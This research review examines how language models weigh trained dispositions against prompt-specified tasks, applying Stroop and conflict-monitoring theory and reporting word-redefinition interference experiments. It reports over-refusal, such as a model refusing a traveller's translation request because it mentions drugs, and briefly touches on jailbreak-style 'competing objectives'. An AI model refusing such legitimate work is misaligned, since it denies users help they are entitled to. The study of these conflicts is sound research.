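# Competition between in-context task demands and trained dispositions in language models

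## Trained dispositions, in-context tasks and how they come to conflict

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Suppose a traveller asks one how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German. The model could translate the question or refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, includes this request as an example and labels the translation correct and the refusal a violation.

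The two responses have different origins. The refusal reflects a *trained disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way that comes from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and appears without any special prompt. Translating is the *in-context task*, which is whatever the current prompt asks for. An *override* occurs when the task, rather than the disposition, determines the response. Psychologists have long studied similar conflicts in people, for instance with the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They have theories about when people follow the task instead of the habit. Whether those theories predict anything about language models depends in part on what dispositions a model has and how it acquired them.

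### How training leaves dispositions in the weights

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and gradually adjust its weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text they could handle.

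A model that learns to predict text well also learns that Paris is the capital of France and that "bank" in a newspaper usually means a financial institution, though nobody writes these facts into the training procedure. Its tendency to favour continuations that fit them is a trained disposition as much as refusal is.

Because the model works with probabilities, a researcher can measure how far it leans one way. The log-probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over the response's tokens:

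$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The *log-probability margin* is the summed token log-probability of the task response minus that of the competing response. When the margin is positive, the task response is more likely under the model. Each extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so the comparison is only fair between responses of similar length.

After pretraining, a language model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, commonly in three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.15 million prompts at this stage for the Instruct version of Olmo 3. Roughly 110,000 of them (about 5%) came from three safety collections, which teach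 a model when to decline requests, among other things.

Preference training comes next. It needs two responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices as a score, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. Direct preference optimization skips the scoring model. For a prompt $q$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, it minimises

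$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid q)}{p_0(y^+\mid q)} - \log\frac{p(y^-\mid q)}{p_0(y^-\mid q)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that limits how far the model drifts from $p_0$. The bracket equals the current log-probability margin between the two responses minus the margin at the start, so a smaller $L$ means a wider margin for the preferred response. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the result as human preference encoded in the model's parameters, though the preferences need not come from humans. Many of the pairs for Olmo 3 rank a large model's response above a small model's.

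If the preferred response in a pair is a refusal, training on that pair makes the model more likely to refuse that prompt and, to a degree that nobody sets in advance, similar prompts. The traveller's request is refused because of this spread. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, use the term *over-refusal* for the refusal of a legitimate task because its content resembles a harmful request. One small model from Meta made this error on 36.7% of their translation prompts.

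The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers now often use a fixed rule to assign the reward. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this as replacing the learned scoring model with a deterministic checker, which can confirm, for example, that a sum is right or that a response has the required number of paragraphs.

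Training instils some dispositions by accident. In preference data, the better response is often also the longer one, and Ettinger and colleagues note that models learn to produce longer responses as well as better ones. To counter this, they discarded conversational pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also acknowledges that training can teach unintended behaviour. It adds that instruction following, safety boundaries and personality often need different training techniques and fail in different ways, which is a reason to doubt that one account of trained dispositions will fit all three.

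### How a prompt sets a task

A prompt can get a model to do something new without changing any of its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it came to wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The task lasts only as long as the prompt does, and a new conversation starts from the same weights, with the same dispositions.

A prompt can set a task through an instruction, examples or format. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, illustrate the first two with capital cities. An instruction tells the model to map a country to its capital and then gives Egypt. Alternatively, the prompt lists examples (Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago, France and Paris) and ends with Egypt, and the model has to work out the rule. Format is the easiest of the three to overlook. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026)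 describes a prompt that consists of the line "Text: Japan" and then the word "Label:". Models mostly fail on it, since nothing indicates what kind of label the prompt calls for. Accuracy rises sharply when "Capital:" replaces "Label:".

The *task cue* is the part of the prompt that signals the task: the instruction, the run of examples, or that single word "Capital:". Cues differ in *salience*, or how strongly they stand out, which researchers can vary by changing prompt properties such as explicitness, repetition and position. Salience must be measured separately from whether the model follows the task over its trained disposition, because otherwise the claim that models follow the task when its cue is salient would be true by definition.

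Models may not always learn from the examples in a prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that models can perform common tasks from examples even when the labels in those examples are random. A model cannot learn a rule from random labels, so in such cases the examples presumably point it to a task that its weights already support.

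### Looking inside the model

Several of the experiments on conflict look at *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally at each layer and token, as well as accuracy and refusals, which can be measured from the model's outputs. Layers are processing steps that run in a fixed order, and a small model such as LLaMA-3.1-8B has thirty-two of them. Each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another.

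A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from the activations. Maskey and colleagues trained probes to tell which of five tasks a prompt had set, and the probes were right 80% of the time at the first layer and 99% by the sixth. However, every translation prompt opened with much the same words, and a probe can succeed on wording alone. Even where a probe picks up more than wording, *Beyond Prediction* (2026) cautions that finding task information in the activations does not show what the model does with it.

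*Activation patching* gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. The researcher copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checks whether the response changes. *Steering* adds or removes a chosen pattern of numbers in the activations while the model runs.

Davidson and colleagues ran models on prompts that successfully set a task, through either instructions or examples, and recorded the average output of each attention head. They then inserted these averages, one head at a time, into runs on uninformative prompts, and kept the twenty heads that most raised the probability of the right answer. They call the sum of those heads' averages a function vector. In the best models, adding the vector from instructions to the activations about a third of the way through the layers raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%, with no instruction in the prompt. So a researcher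 can extract a representation of a task from some prompts and use it in others. Surprisingly few of the top twenty heads were the same for instructions and examples, with seven shared in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. A result about instructions may therefore not carry over to examples, even when both set the same task.

Refusal is not uniform either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven sets of refusals by the direction in which each shifts the model's activations. The directions differ, and those for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. However, steering along any of these directions produces a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

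### Two trained tendencies, one of them cued

A prompt influences a model's output only through weights that training has made responsive to it. Following instructions is itself a trained tendency. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following that they had kept out of development. The model scored 37 after supervised fine-tuning, 34.4 after preference training, 47.6 after reinforcement learning, and 68.1 after a longer run of reinforcement learning. According to Davidson and colleagues, models can pick up a task from examples after pretraining alone, but need post-training to follow instructions.

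Many conflicts between disposition and task are therefore conflicts between two trained tendencies, one of which the prompt has cued. In the traveller's case, the ability to translate comes largely from pretraining, while post-training teaches the model both to do as the user asks and to decline when drugs come up. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) studies another such pair. Models learn to continue patterns in pretraining and to follow instructions in post-training, so a conversation can contain an instruction that conflicts with a pattern.

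When a model follows a trained disposition instead of an in-context task, the disposition may have been strong, or the model's tendency to follow that kind of cue may have been weak. This ambiguity complicates almost any result, and resolving it requires a comparison in which the same cue has no competing disposition. Two models with different post-training can differ in both the strength of the disposition and the tendency to follow the cue.

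Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the early statement of the idea for safety training in *Jailbroken*, where they used the term "competing objectives" for conflicts between a model's capabilities and its safety goals. Competing demands need not involve safety. *Forbidden Facts*, from the same year, reports a test in which Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, had to complete a factual statement truthfully while the prompt forbade the correct answer. The model often gave a wrong one. The researchers divided it into 1,057 components and found that 41 were enough to suppress the forbidden answer reliably, but these 41 varied, and many relied on faulty rules of thumb. This result does not suggest that a single mechanism weighs the two demands and chooses between them. The test covered one small model and one task, and both demands came from the prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about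 conflicts between trained dispositions and in-context tasks.

### When an override is right

Overriding a trained disposition to follow the task in the prompt can be right or wrong, so a high rate of overrides is not good in itself. Suppose a user pastes in a contract that defines "day" as a working day and asks when a ten-day deadline runs out. The model should override its trained disposition to read "day" in the usual sense. Now suppose a prompt presents a request as a routine exercise when the model has good reason to decline it. If the model complies, it has overridden a disposition that it should have followed.

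Whether the task or the trained disposition should prevail depends on a norm independent of both, and some developers publish theirs. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution" of principles, as *SpecEval* (2025) notes, and OpenAI has its *Model Spec*. Under the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, since revised, the model should translate, summarise or classify text that the user supplies even where it should not produce such text unprompted. OpenAI argues that transforming the material adds little risk because the user already has it, and that plenty of legitimate work, such as content moderation, depends on such tasks. However, the model may not add forbidden content, fill in missing parts or correct instructions for doing harm. For translation, the argument is weaker than it looks, since a user who cannot read the original gains information they did not have before.

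OpenAI also ranks its rules by how easily a prompt may override them. No user can override the hard prohibitions. Only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, but an implicit cue is enough to override style guidelines. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. How salient a cue needs to be therefore depends on the disposition it would override. These rules describe intended behavior, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match them.

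Researchers who count over-refusals have to draw the same line. Maskey and colleagues treat a refusal as defensible when the task is open-ended, such as continuing a passage, because the output could restate harmful content. They class translation as a closed task with a bounded response, so they count its refusals as errors, but a faithful translation also restates any harmful content in the original. Their choice agrees with OpenAI's rule and is probably sensible for most sentences a traveller might need, but drawing the line elsewhere would give a different error rate for the same responses.

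## The theory of response competition and conflict monitoring

### The Stroop and flanker tasks

In the Stroop task, which dates from 1935, people name the ink colour of a printed word. When the word GREEN appears in red ink, the right answer is "red", but the habit of reading favours "green". This condition is *incongruent* because habit and task favour different responses. When RED appears in red ink, they favour the same response, so the condition is *congruent*. A row of red Xs is the *neutral* condition because reading it favours no colour word.

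*On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) summarises the human results. People take 350 to 450 milliseconds to read a colour word and 550 to 650 to name a colour. An incongruent word typically delays colour naming by about 100 milliseconds compared with the neutral condition, while a congruent word speeds it up by only 20 to 50. Ink colour has almost no effect on reading. The delay is a form of *interference*, the loss in performance when a competing habit is present. People usually still name the ink correctly, so in this task they follow the instruction but respond more slowly.

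Glaser and Glaser (1982) found that showing a colour 400 milliseconds before a word did not slow reading. This is evidence against the idea that words interfere with colour naming simply because people read words faster than they name colours. If speed were the whole explanation, a colour shown early enough should interfere with reading.

Practice affects which task interferes with the other. In an experiment that Cohen and colleagues describe, MacLeod and Dunbar taught people to use colour words as names for arbitrary shapes. After 288 trials, an incongruent ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, but the shapes' names had no effect on naming the ink. Colour naming, the weaker task in the Stroop experiment, was now the stronger one. Training continued for 20 days. By day 5 the shapes interfered somewhat with colour naming, and by day 20 they interfered strongly, while ink colour no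 longer interfered with shape naming. Habits therefore vary in strength, and whether a habit interferes with another task depends on how strong that task is.

The second standard design is the flanker task, which Eriksen and Eriksen introduced in 1974. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) describes a version in which people see five letters and press one button if the middle letter is S and another if it is H. People are slower and make more errors with SSHSS than with SSSSS. The competing response comes from the experimenter's instructions, which assign a button to each letter, rather than from long practice. The flanker task therefore resembles a prompt with distracting text more than a prompt that goes against a trained disposition.

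### A network with two pathways

Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network that performs the Stroop task. It has one pathway for ink colour and one for words. Each runs from input units through intermediate units to two response units, "red" and "green", which the pathways share. A unit holds a number, its activation, and passes it on through connections of different weights. The net input to unit $j$ is the sum of the activations $a_i$ that reach it, each multiplied by the weight $w_{ij}$ of its connection:

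$$\text{net}_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij}$$

A logistic function, the same $\sigma$ that appears in preference training, turns this into an activation between 0 and 1:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{net}_j}}$$

The network averages net input over time, so activation builds up gradually after a stimulus appears.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Cohen and colleagues presented the word patterns ten times as often as the colour patterns, to reflect people's greater practice at reading, and the word pathway ended up with larger weights. The two pathways are otherwise the same in kind. With only these weights, the network would tend to read the word whatever the task.

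Two *task-demand units*, one for colour naming and one for word reading, prevent this. They use the shape of the logistic function, which is steep when net input is near zero and almost flat when net input is very negative. Intermediate units have a resting bias of about −4, which puts them in the flat part. Switching on a task-demand unit cancels the bias in its own pathway. Suppose a stimulus then adds an input of 2:

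| | Activation before the stimulus | Activation with the stimulus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task input (bias −4) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Task input of 4 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

The same stimulus has almost four times the effect when the task-demand unit is on. That unit only makes one pathway more responsive and carries no information about whether the answer is "red" or "green".

The pathway for the other task stays partly active, however. In the trained network, the word RED sends its intermediate unit an input of 2.63. Without help from the task-demand unit, the net input is 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and the activation is 0.20. Red ink sends 2.20, which without the same help produces an activation of 0.14. The word pathway also has stronger connections from its intermediate units to the responses, which widens the gap. Some word information therefore reaches the responses when the network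 names colours, but much less colour information does when it reads words.

The network keeps a running total for each possible response. On every cycle, it adds a noisy amount to each total that is, on average, proportional to how much more active that response unit is than its strongest competitor. The first total to reach a threshold determines the response, and the number of cycles this takes represents the reaction time. An incongruent word reduces the correct unit's advantage in activation, so its total takes longer to reach the threshold even when the network responds correctly.

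The network reproduced the main Stroop results. Incongruent words slowed it more than congruent words sped it up, as they do in people, although its designers had not built in this asymmetry. The logistic function largely explains it. A response unit with a net input of 2 has an activation of 0.88. Because activation cannot exceed 1, raising the input to 3 adds only 0.07, while lowering it to 1 subtracts 0.15. Earlier theories had often used separate mechanisms to explain the speeding and the slowing.

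Cohen and colleagues' model explains the size of the interference less convincingly. The interference is sometimes more than twice as large when the word itself is coloured as when the word and a colour patch appear in different places. To fit such differences, they changed the resting level of the unattended pathway from one experiment to the next. They also left out how a person gets from hearing an instruction to having the right task-demand unit active. That step is a large part of the problem for a language model, which has to work out the task from the prompt.

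### Conflict as a signal for more control

In the 1990 network, the experimenter sets how active the task-demand units are, but people have to regulate this themselves. Botvinick and colleagues observed that unless a theory explains how people do so, control remains a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. They proposed that the brain monitors *response conflict*, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses, and strengthens control when conflict is high. Questienne, van Dijck and Gevers (2021), in *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks*, give the example of a driver whose light turns green while a policeman still holds up a hand. The driver notices their leg tensing to set off and pays more attention to the policeman.

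To test the proposal, Botvinick and colleagues needed a number for conflict. They started from three requirements that the psychologist Daniel Berlyne had set out around 1960. Conflict should increase with the activation of the competing responses, increase with how many there are, and be greatest when they are equally active. They chose *Hopfield energy*, a quantity from the study of neural networks:

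$$E = -\sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j w_{ij}$$

Incompatible responses inhibit each other, so $w_{ij}$ is negative and the minus sign makes the energy positive. For two responses with $w = -1$, counting the pair once, activations of 0.5 and 0.5 give an energy of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. If only one response is active, the energy is zero. Counting the pair in both directions would double every value but leave the comparisons unchanged.

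They measured this energy in a revised Stroop network whose response units inhibit each other. Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, a reimplementation in code, gives weights of 2.5 from words to responses, 1.5 from colours to responses and −2 between the responses. Energy was highest on incongruent trials and rose further when the researchers weakened the input from the colour-naming unit, so high conflict can indicate that control is too weak for the task.

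Brain imaging results fit this pattern. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the frontal lobe, is more active on incongruent Stroop trials, especially when such trials are rare and people are presumably exerting less control. It also responds when no single habit opposes the task. For example, when people are asked for a verb to go with "bell", it is more active if they say "hear" than if they say the obvious "ring". Questienne and colleagues report that researchers still dispute whether the region detects conflict itself or something that accompanies it, such as time spent on the task. Language models have no such region, so this evidence is relevant to them only because it makes conflict monitoring more plausible as a general method of control.

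In the second part of their study, Botvinick and colleagues let conflict change the level of control $C$ from one trial to the next:

$$C(t+1) = \lambda C(t) + (1-\lambda)\,(\alpha E(t) + \beta)$$

$E(t)$ is the conflict on trial $t$, $\alpha$ sets how strongly control responds to it, and $\beta$ helps set the level to which control returns when there is no conflict. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old level of control that carries over. Control therefore rises when the task is hard and falls when it is easy. For example, suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, and control starts at 1. A trial with energy 0.5 raises control to 2. If the next trial has no conflict, control falls to 1.5.

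In the flanker simulation, $C$ was the amount of attention on the middle letter, out of a fixed total of 3. When $C$ was 1, the network attended equally to the middle and to each side, and when it was 3, the network attended only to the middle. The loop reproduced the smaller interference that people show after an incongruent trial. In the Stroop version, it also reproduced the smaller interference that people show when incongruent trials are common. However, *A neural network model of mathematics anxiety* (Rose, Alashwal et al., 2023) notes that learning and memory may explain such effects instead. *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* (Blais, Robidoux et al., 2007) showed that the Stroop version also fails when the proportion of incongruent trials differs from word to word. The model sets a single level of control for the whole task, so it cannot adjust to particular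 words.

### What Hopfield energy leaves unclear

Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, objects that the energy measure can give the same value when two responses are tied as when one is far ahead. Activations of 0.3 and 0.3 have an energy of 0.09, and so do activations of 0.9 and 0.1.

A little algebra shows why. If two activations have the sum $s$ and the difference $d$, their product is

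$$a_1 a_2 = \frac{s^2 - d^2}{4}$$

Energy thus combines the responses' overall activation with how close their activations are. The lopsided pair has a higher sum than the tied pair but also a large difference, and the two effects cancel. Berlyne wanted a measure that reflected both properties, so some trade-off is unavoidable, but the theory doesn't establish that this is the right one. Nozari prefers to treat conflict as closeness. In her model of speech errors, as *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* describes it, conflict depends on the difference between the two most active words, and a small difference means high conflict.

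Nozari made the objection while defending conflict monitoring against a study in which energy had failed to match a brain signal. She argued that such a failure may count against the measure rather than the theory. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a researcher can always blame the measure. Anyone who tests the theory on language models should therefore choose a measure of conflict before looking at the results.

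### An illustration with two responses

Applied to a language model, the theory might look like this. The following is an illustration and makes no claim about how a language model computes its output. Suppose a model can respond in only two ways, by doing the task or by following a trained disposition. Let $S_T$ be the support for the task response and $S_D$ the support for the disposition's response, and let $p$ be the probability of the task response. Then

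$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = S_T - S_D$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which for two responses equals the log-probability margin. A simple measure of conflict is $p(1-p)$, the Hopfield energy of two responses with activations $p$ and $1-p$ and a weight of −1 between them. Nozari's objection does not apply to this measure because the two activations always sum to 1, so only their closeness can vary.

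In the next table, task support stays at 3 while the disposition gets stronger. Interference is how far $p$ falls below its value in the neutral condition, which is the first row.

| Disposition support | Log-odds | $p$ | Interference | Conflict $p(1-p)$ | Likelier response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 3 | 0.95 | none | 0.05 | task |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.10 | task |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | tie |
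| 5 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.10 | disposition |

Interference grows steadily as the disposition gets stronger, while conflict rises and then falls. Conflict is the same at a disposition support of 1 as at 5, but the task usually wins at 1 and usually loses at 5. A model that refuses the traveller's translation request 99% of the time has severe interference but almost no conflict. So neither a high refusal rate nor a high override rate shows how much conflict there was.

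A stronger task cue can also raise or lower conflict. Adding 2 to the task support in the last row produces a tie and raises conflict from 0.10 to 0.25, while adding 2 in the row above breaks a tie and lowers conflict from 0.25 to 0.10. If conflict rises after a researcher makes an instruction more explicit, the instruction may well be working.

Interference can occur without response conflict. Botvinick and colleagues describe a flanker experiment by Eriksen and Schultz in which the letters T and W called for the same lever movement. People responded more slowly to TWT than to TTT, presumably because the letters took longer to identify. Similarly, an unusual prompt may lower a language model's accuracy because it is hard to process, without activating any competing response, so a good neutral condition has to be as unusual as the prompt it is compared with.

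The measure $p(1-p)$ ignores the overall strength of the two tendencies. Supports of 0 and 0 give the same tie as supports of 10 and 10, so a model with no tendency toward either response gets the same score as one with two strong, opposing tendencies. The measure therefore fails Berlyne's first requirement, that conflict should increase with activation. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure each tendency on prompts where the other is absent.

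### Five predictions

The two theories together yield five predictions about language models.

1. *Stronger dispositions interfere more.* In the 1990 network, a pathway gains strength from frequent and consistent training, and MacLeod and Dunbar's shapes interfered more as practice continued. For a language model, the test is to measure the strength of several dispositions on prompts without the competing task, and then compare how much accuracy or margin each one costs under the same task cue.

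2. *Stronger task cues produce more override.* A more salient cue should act like a more active task-demand unit. Where a disposition is very strong, a better cue may not change which response the model gives, but it should still shift the log-probability margin towards the task.

3. *Conflict peaks near balance.* If researchers use $p(1-p)$ to measure both conflict and balance, this is true by arithmetic and tests nothing. A real test needs a separate sign of conflict, such as a pattern in the activations, and has to show that it is strongest when the two responses are about equally likely.

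4. *Control reduces interference.* Whatever strengthens the task response against its competitor should narrow the gap between the neutral and incongruent conditions.

5. *Conflict raises later control.* After an item with high conflict, interference on the next item should be smaller than after an item with low conflict, even if the two items share no words or answers.

The fourth prediction is harder to test than it looks because control could either add support to the task response or dampen the competing one. Suppose control adds 2 to the task support in the illustration, while disposition support stays at 3. The probability of the task response rises from 0.95 to 0.99 in the neutral condition and from 0.50 to 0.88 in the incongruent condition, so interference in probability falls from 0.45 to 0.11. The difference in log-odds between the two conditions is still 3 because disposition support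 has not changed. Only dampening reduces interference in log-odds. Cohen and colleagues suspected that attention both excites the relevant pathway and inhibits the irrelevant one, but they did not know. Experiments that report only accuracy cannot settle this question for language models either.

The predictions also differ in how strongly they test the theory. Confirming the first two would not favour it over its rivals, because almost any account on which the response depends on two opposing influences implies them. The fifth is the most distinctive, because it requires a system that registers conflict and acts on it. Confirming the others would not indicate whether the fifth holds. *Individual differences in response conflict adaptations* (Keye, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2013) tested 137 people on a task where the shape of an object determined which key to press and its position on the screen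 was a distraction. The size of a person's interference was not associated with how much it changed after an incongruent trial. A language model might likewise show plenty of interference and never adjust to it.

### Limits of the transfer

Most of the human evidence consists of reaction times, which have no direct equivalent in a language model. The model passes every token through the same layers, so a hard choice takes as many steps as an easy one. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can use more tokens on a hard case, but the length of that reasoning also depends on how developers trained them. The log-probability margin is a better substitute because it can reveal interference even when the model gives the right answer. However, it measures only the outcome of the competition, while the 1990 network was built to explain how the competition unfolds over time.

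MacLeod and Dunbar's participants gradually acquired a new habit over 20 days of practice. Prompting a language model does not change its weights, so the only way to repeat that experiment is to train the model further.

The fifth prediction is hard to test in a language model with fixed weights. In the theory, a person's level of control persists from one trial to the next. In such a model, anything that persists has to come through the context, which is the text so far and the activations the model computes from it. But an earlier trial in the context is also an example of the task. If a model names ink colours better after an incongruent item, the cause may be increased control in response to conflict, or it may be a clearer demonstration of the task. An incongruent item shows that the task is to name the ink colour and not the word, whereas a congruent item is consistent with either rule.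 A fair test has to make the task equally clear in both cases.

Finally, Cohen and colleagues trained their network on words and colours separately, so the test was its first exposure to conflict between them. Developers of language models often train on the conflicts themselves, for instance by rewarding a model for translating a sentence that mentions drugs. A model trained this way may translate the traveller's question because it has learned a specific response to such requests, without any competition between refusing and translating. Its output would look the same as if it had overridden a tendency to refuse.

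## Familiar meanings and known facts against what the prompt stipulates

Developers may well train a model to translate sentences about drugs, but they are unlikely to train it on a glossary in which "doctor" means "forest". The conflict created by an arbitrary redefinition is therefore probably new to the model. Redefinitions are also common in practice, since contracts, technical standards and games all give familiar words temporary meanings.

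Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, built a Stroop-style test from familiar word meanings. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to complete the sentence "a word related to 'doctor' is". The correct response under the glossary, called the target, is "forest". The competing response, called the distractor, is "hospital", which is related to the usual meaning of "doctor". The neutral prompt replaces "doctor" in both places with a word with weak associations, such as "class". The target and distractor stay the same, so a general preference for one of them should affect both conditions equally.

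Let $S(x)$ be the log-probability margin of the target over the distractor on prompt $x$. Interference is the average margin over several neutral words minus the margin in the conflict prompt:

$$\Delta = \overline{S(x_{\text{neutral}})} - S(x_{\text{conflict}})$$

The margin is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the margin averaged 16.64 over six neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor". Interference was therefore the difference, 8.61 nats. But a margin of 8.03 still makes "forest", the word that fits the definition, about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital", so a count of right and wrong choices between these two words would show no interference.

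If the glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", the target is "forest" itself rather than a related word such as "tree", so the model can produce it by copying. The neutral prompt allows the same copying, so the comparison is still fair. However, the test may measure how a familiar meaning disturbs copying more than how well a model reasons with a new meaning. A margin between two words also does not show that the model would write either of them.

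### How much familiar meanings interfere

Wang put 176 redefinitions into four prompt formats and tested them on 11 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, counting base (pretrained only) and instruction-tuned versions separately. Average interference was positive in all 11, from 1.31 nats in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 nats in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The share of prompts with positive interference ranged from 61% to 95% across the models.

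The redefinitions fall into four families:

| Family | Example | Distractor | Mean interference (nats) | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "apple" means "river" | fruit | 3.97 | 92% |
| Another sense or entity | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 86% |
| Technical sense | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 84% |
| Antonym | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 70% |

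It makes sense that arbitrary redefinitions interfere most, since "apple" has no trained association with rivers, whereas "jaguar" already has some association with cars that partly supports the new meaning. Antonyms are the closest analogue of the Stroop task and interfere least, possibly because "small" is closely associated with "big", which gives the target some support.

Interference also varied with the format. It averaged 3.15 nats when the prompt presented the redefinition as the rule of a game, 2.06 for a glossary, 1.94 for a definition limited to one passage and 1.75 for a technical document. The order changed from model to model. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the game rule produced less interference (1.38) than the passage definition (2.44). In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the game rule produced 3.46 and the technical document −0.32. Interference survived most changes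 of format, but the comparison does not test whether a more salient cue reduces it. The formats differ in several ways at once, and there is no ranking of their salience independent of the result.

The effects of scale and instruction tuning are easiest to see in the five models that Wang tested in both versions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.31 | 2.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.67 | 2.56 |
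| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.71 | 1.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.67 | 2.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.33 | 1.31 |

In a regression that controls for other properties of the items and models, instruction tuning is associated with 0.74 nats less interference, and larger size is also associated with less. But the single coefficient for tuning hides a difference in the raw averages, where tuning goes with more interference in the two smallest models and less in the three larger ones. Larger size seems to reduce interference only after tuning, since the larger base versions of Qwen and Gemma have more interference than the smaller ones. Perhaps larger models have stronger associations but also learn more from instruction tuning, though five pairs of base and tuned models are too few to tell.

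### Whether stronger associations interfere more

Response competition predicts that stronger dispositions interfere more. To measure their strength separately, Wang gave each model the sentence "a word related to doctor is" without a glossary and recorded how much higher the log-probability of "hospital" was than that of "forest". Across 7,744 combinations of item, format and model, each extra nat of this difference was associated with 0.114 nats more interference, after controlling for word frequency, prompt format and several other properties. An analysis that also allowed for random variation between items and between models gave the same estimate, with a wide 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.21.

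The average combines families with very different slopes. The slope was 0.202 for arbitrary redefinitions, 0.185 for technical senses and 0.150 for other senses and entities, but 0.026 for antonyms, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Antonyms were the largest family, with 80 of the 176 items, so a shortage of data does not explain their low slope. The upper end of their 95% interval (0.070) is below the lower end of every other family's interval.

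The prediction holds in three families and fails in the antonym family, which most resembles the Stroop task. The wording may be responsible, since the antonym prompts ask for "a synonym of" the word and the others ask for "a word related to" it. Wang acknowledges that separating the two explanations would require varying the wording within a family. Even the positive slopes are correlational, and words with strong associations may differ from other words in ways that the regression does not capture. MacLeod and Dunbar, by contrast, strengthened a habit through practice and found that its interference grew.

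In the two-response illustration, the log-odds equal task support minus disposition support. So if a definition only added support for "forest" and left the association between "doctor" and "hospital" intact, each nat of prior advantage should reduce the margin by roughly one nat. The slopes show a reduction of about a fifth of a nat at most. This suggests that the definition weakens the familiar association as well as outweighing it, which is the kind of control that reduces interference in log-odds. Wang does not draw this conclusion, and it is tentative, because noise in the measurement of prior strength would also flatten the slopes.

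### Restoring the stipulated answer

To find out which activations could undo the interference, Wang used activation patching on antonym items in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The experiment copied activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at up to three positions. For "small means big", these were the defined word ("small"), the word that supplies its new meaning ("big") and the later "small" in the question. Recovery is

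$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}{M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}$$

where $M$ is the margin between target and distractor. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the neutral margin.

Patching all three positions gave an average recovery between 0.92 and 1.06, depending on the model. At the same layer, the best pair of positions gave between 0.59 and 0.89. That pair was always the two occurrences of the defined word, which are the only places where the neutral and conflict prompts differ. The word "big" is the same in both prompts, but its activations also contributed to the recovery.

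Wang then kept the patches at the two occurrences of "small" but took the activation for "big" from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and average recovery was below zero in every model. The figures for each answer in the base version of Gemma-2-2B are changes in *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| Patch | Stipulated answer | Familiar answer | Margin |
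|---|---|---|---|
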